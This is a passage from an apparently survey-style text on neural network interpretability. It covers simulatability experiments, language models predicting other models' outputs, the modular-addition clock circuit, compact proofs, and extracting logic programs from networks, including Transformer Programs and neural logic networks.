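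Interactions between parts cause a different problem, even for a reader who makes no errors. In the XOR network, switching on the first input raises the output by 1 if the second input is off and lowers it by 1 if the second input is on. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so each input's average effect is zero. Someone who knew only these averages would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the output. To avoid such mistakes, a reader has to know how the parts behave in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

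Knowledge of the parts is more useful for narrower questions. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict that the network would fail on long lists, without simulating the whole network.

### A classifier with separate parts

Interactions can also undermine explanations that researchers build into a model. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine them. Some of these models explain their decisions by attributing evidence to regions of the image, such as a bird's head or wing. But attention has already mixed information from different patches by then, so evidence attributed to the head may come from the wing.

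To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran each region through the network without the rest of the image. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 55.9% for a model called PDiscoFormer, and from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to random guessing, for another called ProtoViT. Across five models of this kind, blotting out the other parts of a picture changed between 8% and 52% of the evidence credited to a part, and blotting out the part itself left at least 62% of that evidence.

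Tomczyk and colleagues then built a model that processes six parts of the bird separately and lets information pass only within pairs of parts. The score for each species is a sum of up to 21 terms, six for the parts and 15 for the pairs. The model was slightly less accurate than the same model with full attention (91.9% compared with 92.6%). The contribution shown for a part closely matched the effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that both measures rank the parts in the same order, and no other model exceeded 0.34.

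In another test, the researchers replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. For the model with separate parts, swapping one term in the original explanation correctly predicted the new decision in all 1,040 edits. For the version with full attention, the same method was right 84% of the time. But the edit changed that version's answer to the other species in only 5.7% of cases, so always predicting no change might have been more accurate.

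A computer made these predictions. The researchers also ran a pilot study with 33 people, who saw a photograph and four explanations, each for a different species, and had to pick the explanation for the true species. The researchers counted how often these picks matched the model's choice and called this simulatability, although they had not asked anyone to predict that choice.

| Explanations | Participant's pick matched the model's choice | Participant picked the true species |
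|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 51.5% | 43.4% |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map of important areas) | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 25.3% |

Guessing among the four would give about 25%. Each method received 99 answers, so the lead over ProtoViT in the first column is five answers. Tomczyk and colleagues report no significance test for it. The percentages imply that the model with separate parts was wrong in 50 of its trials. In those trials, participants picked the model's wrong species 23 times and the true one 15 times, so the explanations may have drawn them towards the model's choice. Still, they missed that choice about half the time, although the terms determine it exactly. The explanations gave the parts' contributions as percentages, which may have made it hard to compare the total scores of different species.

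In another task, participants judged from one explanation whether the model was right. When shown the separate parts, they could see which ones the model relied on but could not tell whether those were the right ones, and they scored 53.4%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did best with the heat maps (64.6%).

### Correct predictions without insight

A person can also predict a model's output without knowing anything about its parts. The simplest way is to memorise a lookup table. Anyone who knows the four rows of the XOR table can predict the outputs of all three XOR networks described earlier without knowing what their hidden units represent.

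A person can also calculate the output by rote. The philosopher John Searle described an extreme case in 1980, known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English, and people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as sensible answers. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

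The Chinese room is relevant to transparency because it shows that a person can carry out every step of a procedure without learning what its symbols mean. The lender's formula with unexplained inputs a and b is a simpler example. But the Chinese room does not show that the rules have no intuitive explanation, because a Chinese speaker who read the book might be able to explain many of them. The room is also not simulatable in Lipton's sense, since a book that could answer any question would be far too long to use in reasonable time. Searle's critics reply that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Settling whether machines can understand, however, would not tell us whether a person can understand a particular machine.

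A third way to predict a model's output is to know the right answer. Most people can predict what a pocket calculator will display for 17 × 6 without knowing anything about its circuits. This works better the more accurate the model is, so a model that never makes mistakes can be the easiest to predict and still be completely opaque. Similarly, participants in the Island Game trial often found the best move without being able to state the rule.

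### How simulatability became a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward and counterfactual tests check only the result of a simulation, not the calculations that Lipton's definition requires. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal define simulatability by the result, calling a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". They take this to indicate that the person understands why the model gives its outputs, but a person can predict a calculator's answers without understanding how it produces them.

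They also changed the counterfactual test. They showed people an input that had already been changed and asked for the new output, rather than asking them to find a change that would alter the output. This version is easier to run on a large scale, but also easier to get right by luck, because a guess between two outputs is right half the time. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the original version, which requires some idea of which inputs matter.

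Their experiment was the first to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could account for what the students already knew.

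Half of the networks' outputs in the test were wrong, so that knowing the correct label would not help a person predict them. Half were also positive, so always answering "positive" would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, the output changed in half of the cases, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

The researchers tried five kinds of explanation, and few helped. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data (p = 0.014) but by only 1 point on the reviews. Another method, which shows a similar example from the training data, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points (p = 0.032) but did not help in the forward test. The paper reports 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one result with p below 0.05, so even these gains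 are uncertain. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations helped them.

One of the failures shows why a true statement about a part may be of little use. The network had classified a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, and an explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for this result. Participants then had to predict the network's output for a changed review, which had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with other changes. The explanation did not help them because it did not cover reviews without "bittersweet".

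### Language models as the people being tested

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use language models as the predictors, or simulators. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The simulators predicted the outputs of classifiers, models that sorted short texts into categories, for example biographies by profession or reviews by whether they were positive. As in Hase and Bansal's test, half of these classifiers' answers were wrong.

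The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without any explanations or examples of the model's answers. Because the test balanced the model's right and wrong answers, always giving the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the model's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Simulators can probably do this because the same difficult texts mislead both them and the model. Balancing the answers therefore still leaves an advantage to simulators that make mistakes similar to the model's.

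Explanations raised these scores only a little for three of the four simulators, across all three families of explanation tested. In one comparison, the model had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave much less helpful words, "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against "dentist". But the average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well on their own.

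An earlier version of the test tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulators had to learn what each label meant from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation that gave the original name, for instance by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". This baseline beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the model reaches its answers. A method can therefore rank highly in this test by revealing the category names. All of the simulators were fairly small (up to 15 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might make better use of real explanations.

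### Do models' own explanations help?

Other studies from 2026 are more positive about explanations that language models give of their own answers. The largest is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for yes-or-no judgements on cases from real datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

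(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the explanation has provided 10 of a possible 30 points, so the gain is 33%.

The gain was between 11% and 37% for every model tested, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation removes what the predictors already knew, but an explanation could still help by teaching them about heart disease rather than about the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Explanations from a model with no access to how the first one worked therefore gave around nine tenths of the benefit. The difference was small but consistent, and they interpret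 it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

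*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this randomness affects the scores. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the most common answer to every question would have a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

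People seem to benefit less than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. An explanation can evidently make people feel they understand a model without making them much better at predicting it.

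One language model in the same study improved by about 15 percentage points on average, and the other by about 30. Some of this improvement may be because they declined to answer less often. The weaker model started at 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is below chance and suggests that it often declined to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

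The type of explanation also affects how well outputs can be predicted. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict three other models' answers to questions about a passage of text. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning behind an earlier answer raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations given after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Reasoning from one of the three models, Llama, raised the share by 24.0 points when used to predict Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points when used to predict the other two. Most of the benefit came from information about the passage, such as whether it contained the answer.

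| Study | Who predicted | Check for other routes to the answer | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Explainable AI* | 32 students | Half of the model's answers were wrong | Clear gains in few cases |
| Poché and colleagues | Four language models | Half of the answers were wrong; some tests hid category names | Small gains; a label-leaking baseline won when names were hidden |
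| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Explanations from other models | 4 to 11 points, most of which another model's explanation also provided |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | 28 people and two language models | Seven ways of changing the question | 2 points for people, about 15 or 30 for language models |
| Hong and Roth, text passages | One language model, with a second as a check | Reasoning used to predict other models | 18 to 24 points for step-by-step reasoning, most of which carried over |

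These results are more compatible than they look. Poché and colleagues mostly used familiar tasks and tested the simulators on new texts, where an explanation of an earlier text might not apply. Mayne and colleagues tested predictors on cases very similar to the explained one, and on questions that are harder to answer from general knowledge, such as whether a cancer would return. Both conditions make an explanation more likely to help. In every study that checked, however, much of the apparent benefit came from information about the task.

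### A network that adds on a clock

In one small network, people could easily predict the output but had to work hard to find out what the parts do. The network's task is modular addition, which here means taking two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. Once the network has learned the task, anyone can predict its answers in seconds by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, but they can do this without knowing how the network computes them.

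Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the small transformer they studied turns addition into rotation around a circle, as a clock face does. To find the time 7 hours after 9 o'clock, one can turn the hour hand 270 degrees from 12 for the 9 and another 210 degrees for the 7. The total of 480 degrees is one full turn plus 120 degrees, so the hand points to 4.

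The network does this with 113 positions instead of 12, and at several speeds of rotation, or frequencies. For a frequency k, each step of 1 turns the hand by an angle ω = 2πk/113. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The network converts a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these to get the position after both turns. They use the identities cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
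3. For each possible answer c, the output layer calculates cos(ω(a+b−c)), and adds up the results for all the frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

The last step works because the cosine of zero is 1, its highest value, so the correct c gets the full score at every frequency. One frequency would be enough in theory, but the margin would be tiny. The table gives the scores with two example frequencies, 1 and 40.

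| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 too high | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 3 too high | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |
| 48 too high | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

At frequency 1, an answer that is 1 too high scores almost as well as the correct one. That answer scores much lower at frequency 40, where an answer that is 48 too high scores almost as well as the correct one but does poorly at frequency 1. With both frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 3 too high or too low, and more frequencies would widen the gap between the correct answer's score and theirs. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

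Nanda and colleagues tested this account in three ways, and all three tests supported it. They looked for the predicted waves in the network's weights and in the values that pass between its layers, and they removed individual frequencies. If the account is right, removing a frequency that the algorithm uses should damage the answers, while removing the others should do little harm. Unlike the label tests for sparse autoencoder features, the removal test checks what the network uses.

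Knowing the algorithm does not help anyone predict the network's ordinary answers. Following it by hand would mean scoring 113 possible answers at three to eight frequencies, which takes 339 to 904 cosine calculations, and adding the two numbers is much quicker. Knowing the algorithm does help with questions that a person can't answer from the outputs, such as what will happen if someone removes a frequency.

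During training, the network first memorises the sums it has seen and fails on new ones. Much later it quite suddenly gets the new ones right, which researchers call grokking. Someone who watched only its answers to new sums would have seen little progress before the jump, but Nanda and colleagues measured the rotation mechanism directly and found that it had been growing gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes in its summary of their work that the parts responsible for the jump were in place before it happened.

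Other networks give the same answers by different means. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews work showing that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for modular addition, although it argues that the mechanisms share a more abstract algorithm. It also cites work on networks without attention that use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here. A person who can predict one of these networks perfectly can predict them all, but still has to look inside each one to learn which mechanism it uses.

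Whether the parts look meaningful can also depend on how researchers describe them. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because they were analyzed with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

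The same trick works with remainders after division by 7. The powers of 3, from 3⁰ to 3⁵, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, one can replace them with 3³ and 3⁴ and add the exponents to get 3⁷. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁷ leaves the same remainder as 3¹, which is 3. Multiplying directly gives 24, which also leaves a remainder of 3. Somebody who found no pattern in the network's parts before this discovery would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.

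### From a mechanism to a proof

Tests made it very plausible that the network uses the clock algorithm, but they did not prove how often its answers are right. For modular addition, a computer can find this out by trying all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Checking every case becomes impractical for larger inputs, where understanding the parts may allow a proof with less computation.

Gross and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with a different small transformer, which finds the largest number in a list. If a list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. But if the network works by attending most to the largest number, a proof might need to check only how its attention treats each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers.

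*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which researchers turn their explanation into a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A person does not have to trust the explanation, because a wrong one leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the mechanism allowed shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the network's true accuracy.

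These proofs connect the parts to the output without anyone having to simulate the model, but so far only for very simple networks. The transformer that Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and no hidden units outside its attention mechanism. They could not shorten one part of the proof much, and they report that the proofs gave no new kind of insight into the network.

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is that a network never follows a neat algorithm exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose 50 deviations each raise or lower the score of the correct answer by 0.02. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 0.14. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way and add up to 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right,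 but the proof will fail. They suggest that future work could aim for guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to obtain but would not rule out rare failures.

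## Does rewriting a neural network as a logic program make it transparent?

If rules are easier to read than weights, people could translate a network into rules and read those instead. An exact translation always exists for networks of threshold units. Whether the translation helps a reader depends on what the units do and how many rules it takes to describe them.

### Two notations for one function

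The translation from programs to networks came first. In 1994 Hölldobler and Kalinke showed that a network of threshold units with one hidden layer can carry out any propositional logic program (one without variables, such as the steam-engine program). Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler describe the construction in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. Each atom has an input unit and an output unit, and each clause has a hidden unit that fires when all the clause's conditions hold. The hidden unit for `leak :- valve_closed, pressure_loss.` could have two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. An output unit fires when the hidden unit for at least one of its clauses fires.

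The network therefore takes the atoms that are true now and returns those that follow in one step. Logicians call this function the program's consequence operator. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs gives the next step. Hitzler's *Corollaries on the fixpoint completion* uses a known way of rewriting programs to extend results about this operator to programs with several consistent answers. In a network for the duty roster, each of the two answers would be a stable state.

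Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, turns each unit of a network into a single rule. The unit becomes the head, its inputs become the conditions, and the rule keeps the unit's weights and threshold. The proof that the network and the program agree is short, because each rule calculates the same sum as its unit. But the weights are no easier to understand in the rule than in the network. The rule becomes an ordinary clause only when every weight is 1 and the threshold equals the number of inputs, so that the unit fires only if all its inputs are on.

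The XOR network fares better, because each of its units amounts to a simple combination of "and", "or" and "not":

```
h1 :- x1.
h1 :- x2.
h2 :- x1, x2.
y :- h1, not(h2).
```

The translation removes the arithmetic, and a reader can see "at least one, but not both" almost immediately. Little else changes. The predicates h1 and h2 still have no meaningful names, and working out an answer takes the same steps as before. The other two XOR networks would give different programs, so this translation preserves how each network works.

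### How many rules one unit needs

Suppose a unit has 20 inputs and fires when at least 10 of them are on. If the rules may mention only the inputs, the program needs a separate rule for each set of ten inputs, or 184,756 rules. No shorter list works, because when exactly ten inputs are on, some rule must apply, and that rule must require all ten. If it didn't require one of them, it would still apply after that input was switched off, and the program would wrongly output yes with only nine on. Reading the program at one rule a second would take about 51 hours. The unit itself has only 21 numbers (20 weights and a threshold), and "at least 10 of 20" describes its behavior completely.

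Auxiliary predicates make the program much shorter. At least four of the first seven inputs are on if at least four of the first six are, or if at least three of the first six are and the seventh is too:

```
at_least_4_of_7 :- at_least_4_of_6.
at_least_4_of_7 :- at_least_3_of_6, x7.
```

Defining "at least 10 of 20" this way takes 110 predicates and 210 clauses. These predicates have clear names only because the weights are all equal. With weights such as 0.83 and −1.27, a predicate might stand for "the first seven inputs contribute at least 2.4". That definition is exact but means nothing to someone who wants to know about patients or loans. Invented predicates can have the same problem.

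### Extracting rules from a network's answers

Lehmann and colleagues do not translate the units at all. They treat each input and output as a statement that is either true or false, and work from the network's answers:

1. Run the network on every combination of inputs.
2. Whenever an output is on, write a clause with that output as its head and the whole combination as its conditions, with "not" before each input that is off.
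3. If two clauses for the same output differ only in whether one input is on or off, that input makes no difference there. Remove it and keep one clause.
4. Delete any clause that has all the conditions of another clause for the same output, plus some more.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The researchers tried this on a network trained with five statements about the Loch Ness monster, such as "it is immortal" and "it is a dragon". The 32 combinations of inputs gave 72 clauses. Sixteen of these were for "immortal", one for each combination in which "fairy-tale creature" was on. Removing the four irrelevant inputs one at a time reduced the sixteen clauses to eight, four, two and then one, `immortal :- fairy_tale.` The finished program had five clauses and was identical to the one the researchers had used to generate the training data.

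Lehmann and colleagues write that without the shortening steps, the rules are typically "as hard to understand as the trained network itself". Even with those steps, some programs stay long. They also shortened complete tables of correct answers for two standard test problems, each with 432 cases and six attributes. One table came down to four clauses. The other came down to 104, for a problem where the answer is yes when exactly two of the six attributes have their first value. They attribute this mainly to how they had encoded the attributes as on-off inputs. With a more convenient encoding, 15 rules are enough, one for each pair of attributes, but "exactly two" is still easier to understand.

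The shortest program may not be unique either. If the clauses contain no "not", Lehmann and colleagues prove that there is exactly one fully reduced program and that it is the smallest. With "not", several programs can tie. Suppose a network's output is on when a and c are both on, when both are off, and when b and c are on without a. Two clauses cover the first two situations, and either of these would complete the program:

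```
y :- not(a), b.
y :- b, c.
```

Both programs match the network in every case, but a reader of one would learn that b matters when a is off, and a reader of the other would learn that b matters when c is on.

The work doubles with each extra input, so the method soon becomes impractical. Lehmann and colleagues expect very large problems to require approximations, for instance giving up the guarantee that the program is correct.

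An extracted program also describes only the network's input-output behavior. All three XOR networks yield the same two clauses, `y :- x1, not(x2).` and `y :- x2, not(x1).`, although they compute XOR differently. As long as the network still produces the answers, these clauses are what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation. If people replace the network with the clauses, they have a new model that is transparent, but the original network is no more transparent than before.

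### Shorter programs that disagree with the network

People can shorten a program by accepting some mistakes. Suppose a unit has nine inputs, with a weight of 6 on the first and 1 on each of the others, and a threshold of 6. It fires if the first input is on or if at least six of the other eight are. An exact program needs 29 rules. The single rule `y :- x1.` agrees with the unit in 475 of the 512 cases, or 93%, but it is wrong every time the unit fires without the first input. If the first input is a common symptom and the others are rare signs that together indicate the same disease, the short rule misses the patients who have only the rare signs, and a doctor would also be likely to miss them.

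Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, faced the same choice when translating small transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The translation is exact if the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale the values passing between layers, behave like fixed linear operations. However, every path through the network becomes a separate variable. A transformer with four attention heads per layer starts with two variables, for the tokens and their positions, and would have 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, would have about 49 trillion.

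Huang and colleagues write, "Faithful translation alone does not yield interpretability." They therefore removed parts with little effect on the output and replaced learned tables of numbers with simple operations where they could. They accepted a program if it made the same predictions as the transformer, at every position that counted in training, for at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced short programs, such as one that finds a majority by counting, from transformers that could handle inputs longer than those used in training. It did not succeed on transformers without this ability. The method can uncover a simple algorithm only if the network already uses one.

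Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) say in *Weights to Code* that superposition is a major obstacle to extracting programs from transformers, so they designed a new kind of transformer for program extraction. Other researchers have been building networks with readable rules for years.

### Learning rules by gradient descent

Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind introduced an early version, differentiable ILP, in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. Some ILP systems generate a large set of candidate clauses from templates, give each clause an on-off switch, and search for a setting of the switches that fits the examples. Differentiable ILP lets the switches take values between on and off, so gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts a network's weights.

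The system learned recursive programs with invented predicates. It performed reasonably well with up to 20% of its training examples mislabelled, and it could take its facts from a network that read handwritten digits. But it used so much memory that its predicates could have at most two arguments. Shakarian and Simari (2023), in *Extensions to Generalized Annotated Logic and an Equivalent Neural Architecture*, add that it needs a great many templates and that the rules it learns have weights. A weight of 0.6, for example, doesn't settle whether a clause belongs to the program. They proposed a network with two-valued weights that would avoid both problems. They proved results about the logic behind it but had not built it.

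### Transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that software could convert it into Python code after training. In an ordinary transformer, the layers add their results into one shared list of numbers for each token. In a Transformer Program, each result is a separate named variable. A typical attention head reads three variables, comparing two to choose a token and copying the third from that token. Other parts count matches or look up an answer in a table. Each part starts with a mixture of the available choices, which training gradually narrows to one.

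On five of seven small tasks, such as reversing a short list, the best programs scored above 99%. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the small tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. A program that found the names of people, places and organisations in news reports scored 76.1 on F1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. F1 takes into account both missed names and false alarms.

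Code that is readable line by line can still be strange. One program for sorting was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that combine its results. One of its attention heads attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling most of the later ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to put a 1 in first or second place, which is sensible, but no person would sort a list this way. Friedman and colleagues suggest thinking of programs for complex tasks as collections of readable features, not as single readable algorithms.

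Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined larger programs and judged them more strictly. Earlier work had measured the share of output tokens that were correct, and they also measured the share of complete answers that were correct. When the task was to list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent, the best program got 82.9% of the tokens right but only 16.5% of the complete answers.

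For the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have returned 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to its source. One part correctly counted four 4s. The program then multiplied this count by a learned weight for each possible answer and added the results to the scores for second place:

| Contribution | Score for 3 (correct) | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
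| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The counting part is easy to explain, and its result was right. The mistake comes from the weights, about −2.15 and −0.36 for each 4, which have no such explanation. A Transformer Program's final step is still a weighted sum, even though the program looks like ordinary code. This program and a retrained version each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts. Lee and colleagues explained particular mistakes without working out the whole ranking algorithm.

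Reading the code was more useful in a simpler task, replacing each value in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. One program got every test sequence right, but a verification tool found that it failed on seven 4s in a row, returning 6 instead of 7. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five new models were right on all 335,922 possible sequences of up to seven values.

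Forcing each part to use a single choice can also destroy what a model has learned. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of its answers right while its parts still used mixtures of choices. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got about 14% right.

### Networks made of "and" and "or"

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that do not end in a weighted sum. Each hidden unit is an "and" of some inputs, and each output unit is an "or" of some hidden units. The weights into an "and" unit lie between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.8 means the unit requires the input with probability 0.8, and a negative weight means it may require the input to be absent. After training, the researchers replace each of these weights with −1, 0 or 1, whichever gives the smallest error, and remove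 any that are unnecessary. Weights of 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15 on "ball", "green" and "heavy" might become 1, −1 and 0, which gives "a ball that is not green". The researchers use only two main layers because deeper networks would be harder to train and interpret.

They compared their networks with RRL and XGBoost. RRL is an earlier "and" and "or" network that, unlike theirs, ends in a weighted sum. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees, and they consider it uninterpretable. The table gives average F1 scores and numbers of rules.

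| Problem | Neural logic network | Rules | RRL | Rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has X won at noughts and crosses? | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 | 99.3 |
| Exactly two of six attributes | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 | 99.0 |
| Income above $50,000 | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 | 70.5 |
| Which way a balance tips | 53.8 | 72 | 78.8 | 169 | 66.9 |

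For noughts and crosses, the network found the eight winning lines and nothing else. It also did well on the chess endgame from Shapiro's work in the 1980s. On the income data it was much less accurate than RRL, and its 69 rules were not easy to read because they averaged more than 22 conditions each.

The balance problem shows that rules are not always the most readable form. A balance tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater, which takes two multiplications to check. But Perreault and colleagues point out that their networks could represent the problem only by listing all 625 cases.

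For kidney disease, Perreault and colleagues merged five networks and found four rules that correctly classified all 400 people in the dataset. According to one rule, anyone with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. The rule is so easy to read that a doctor would immediately notice it is false in general. The researchers warn that the dataset is small and that the rules are only suggestions for further research.

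The rules can also differ from one training run to the next. In an early test on noughts and crosses, a network replaced the rules for the two diagonal wins with the rule that X wins if a diagonal has no O on it, which gives the same answers on a finished board. Perreault and colleagues note that such alternatives can be informative, but could also lead different users to draw different conclusions from the same data.

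### Do hybrids lose what makes ILP attractive?

In 2020, Leech and colleagues doubted that combining ILP with neural networks was worthwhile, writing that the hybrids "would lose most of what we like about ILP in the first place". Besides transparency, they liked that users of an ILP system can impose requirements on the program, restrict what the system may learn, and verify and edit the result.

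Later results support their claim about requirements. An ILP user can add a requirement to the background knowledge, and some systems then return only programs that satisfy it. Shakarian and Simari found no strong guarantee of this kind in differentiable ILP or in several other hybrid systems, some of which only penalise violations during training.

Verification has remained possible, but only for small problems. Lee and colleagues could check every short sequence for the counting task. On a harder counting task, their solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours, so they ran the program on every length-eight input instead.

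How easily a person can edit a model depends on how it combines its rules. Perreault and colleagues took 24 rules for detecting attacks on computer networks and adapted them to identify types of attack by copying the rules, removing unnecessary parts and adjusting their probabilities. The adapted model kept 17 rules and learned no new ones. It scored 89 on the training data but only 61 on test data that included new kinds of attack. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the entire model so that the counting program could answer 7. A person who adds a new answer to a weighted sum also has to find suitable weights for it.

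The claim about transparency is too broad. It fits RRL and the larger Transformer Programs well, since a reader can understand many of their rules and still not know how the weights will combine them. But the neural logic network for noughts and crosses is as readable as anything an ILP system produces. Networks like this one do well mainly when a short set of rules describes the task, which is also where ILP does well. Their rules also lack the variables that link one object to another in even a small ILP program, so they can't express the grandparent rule. Differentiable ILP can express such rules, but it ran out of memory on larger problems.

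Leech and colleagues suggested keeping the two models separate. People would give an ILP system examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, check and correct the rules it learned, and pass those rules to another learning system as requirements. The rules would be easy to read, but they would only describe what the second system should do. If that system were a neural network, somebody would still have to check whether it followed them, because most training methods make a network more likely to meet a requirement but don't guarantee it.
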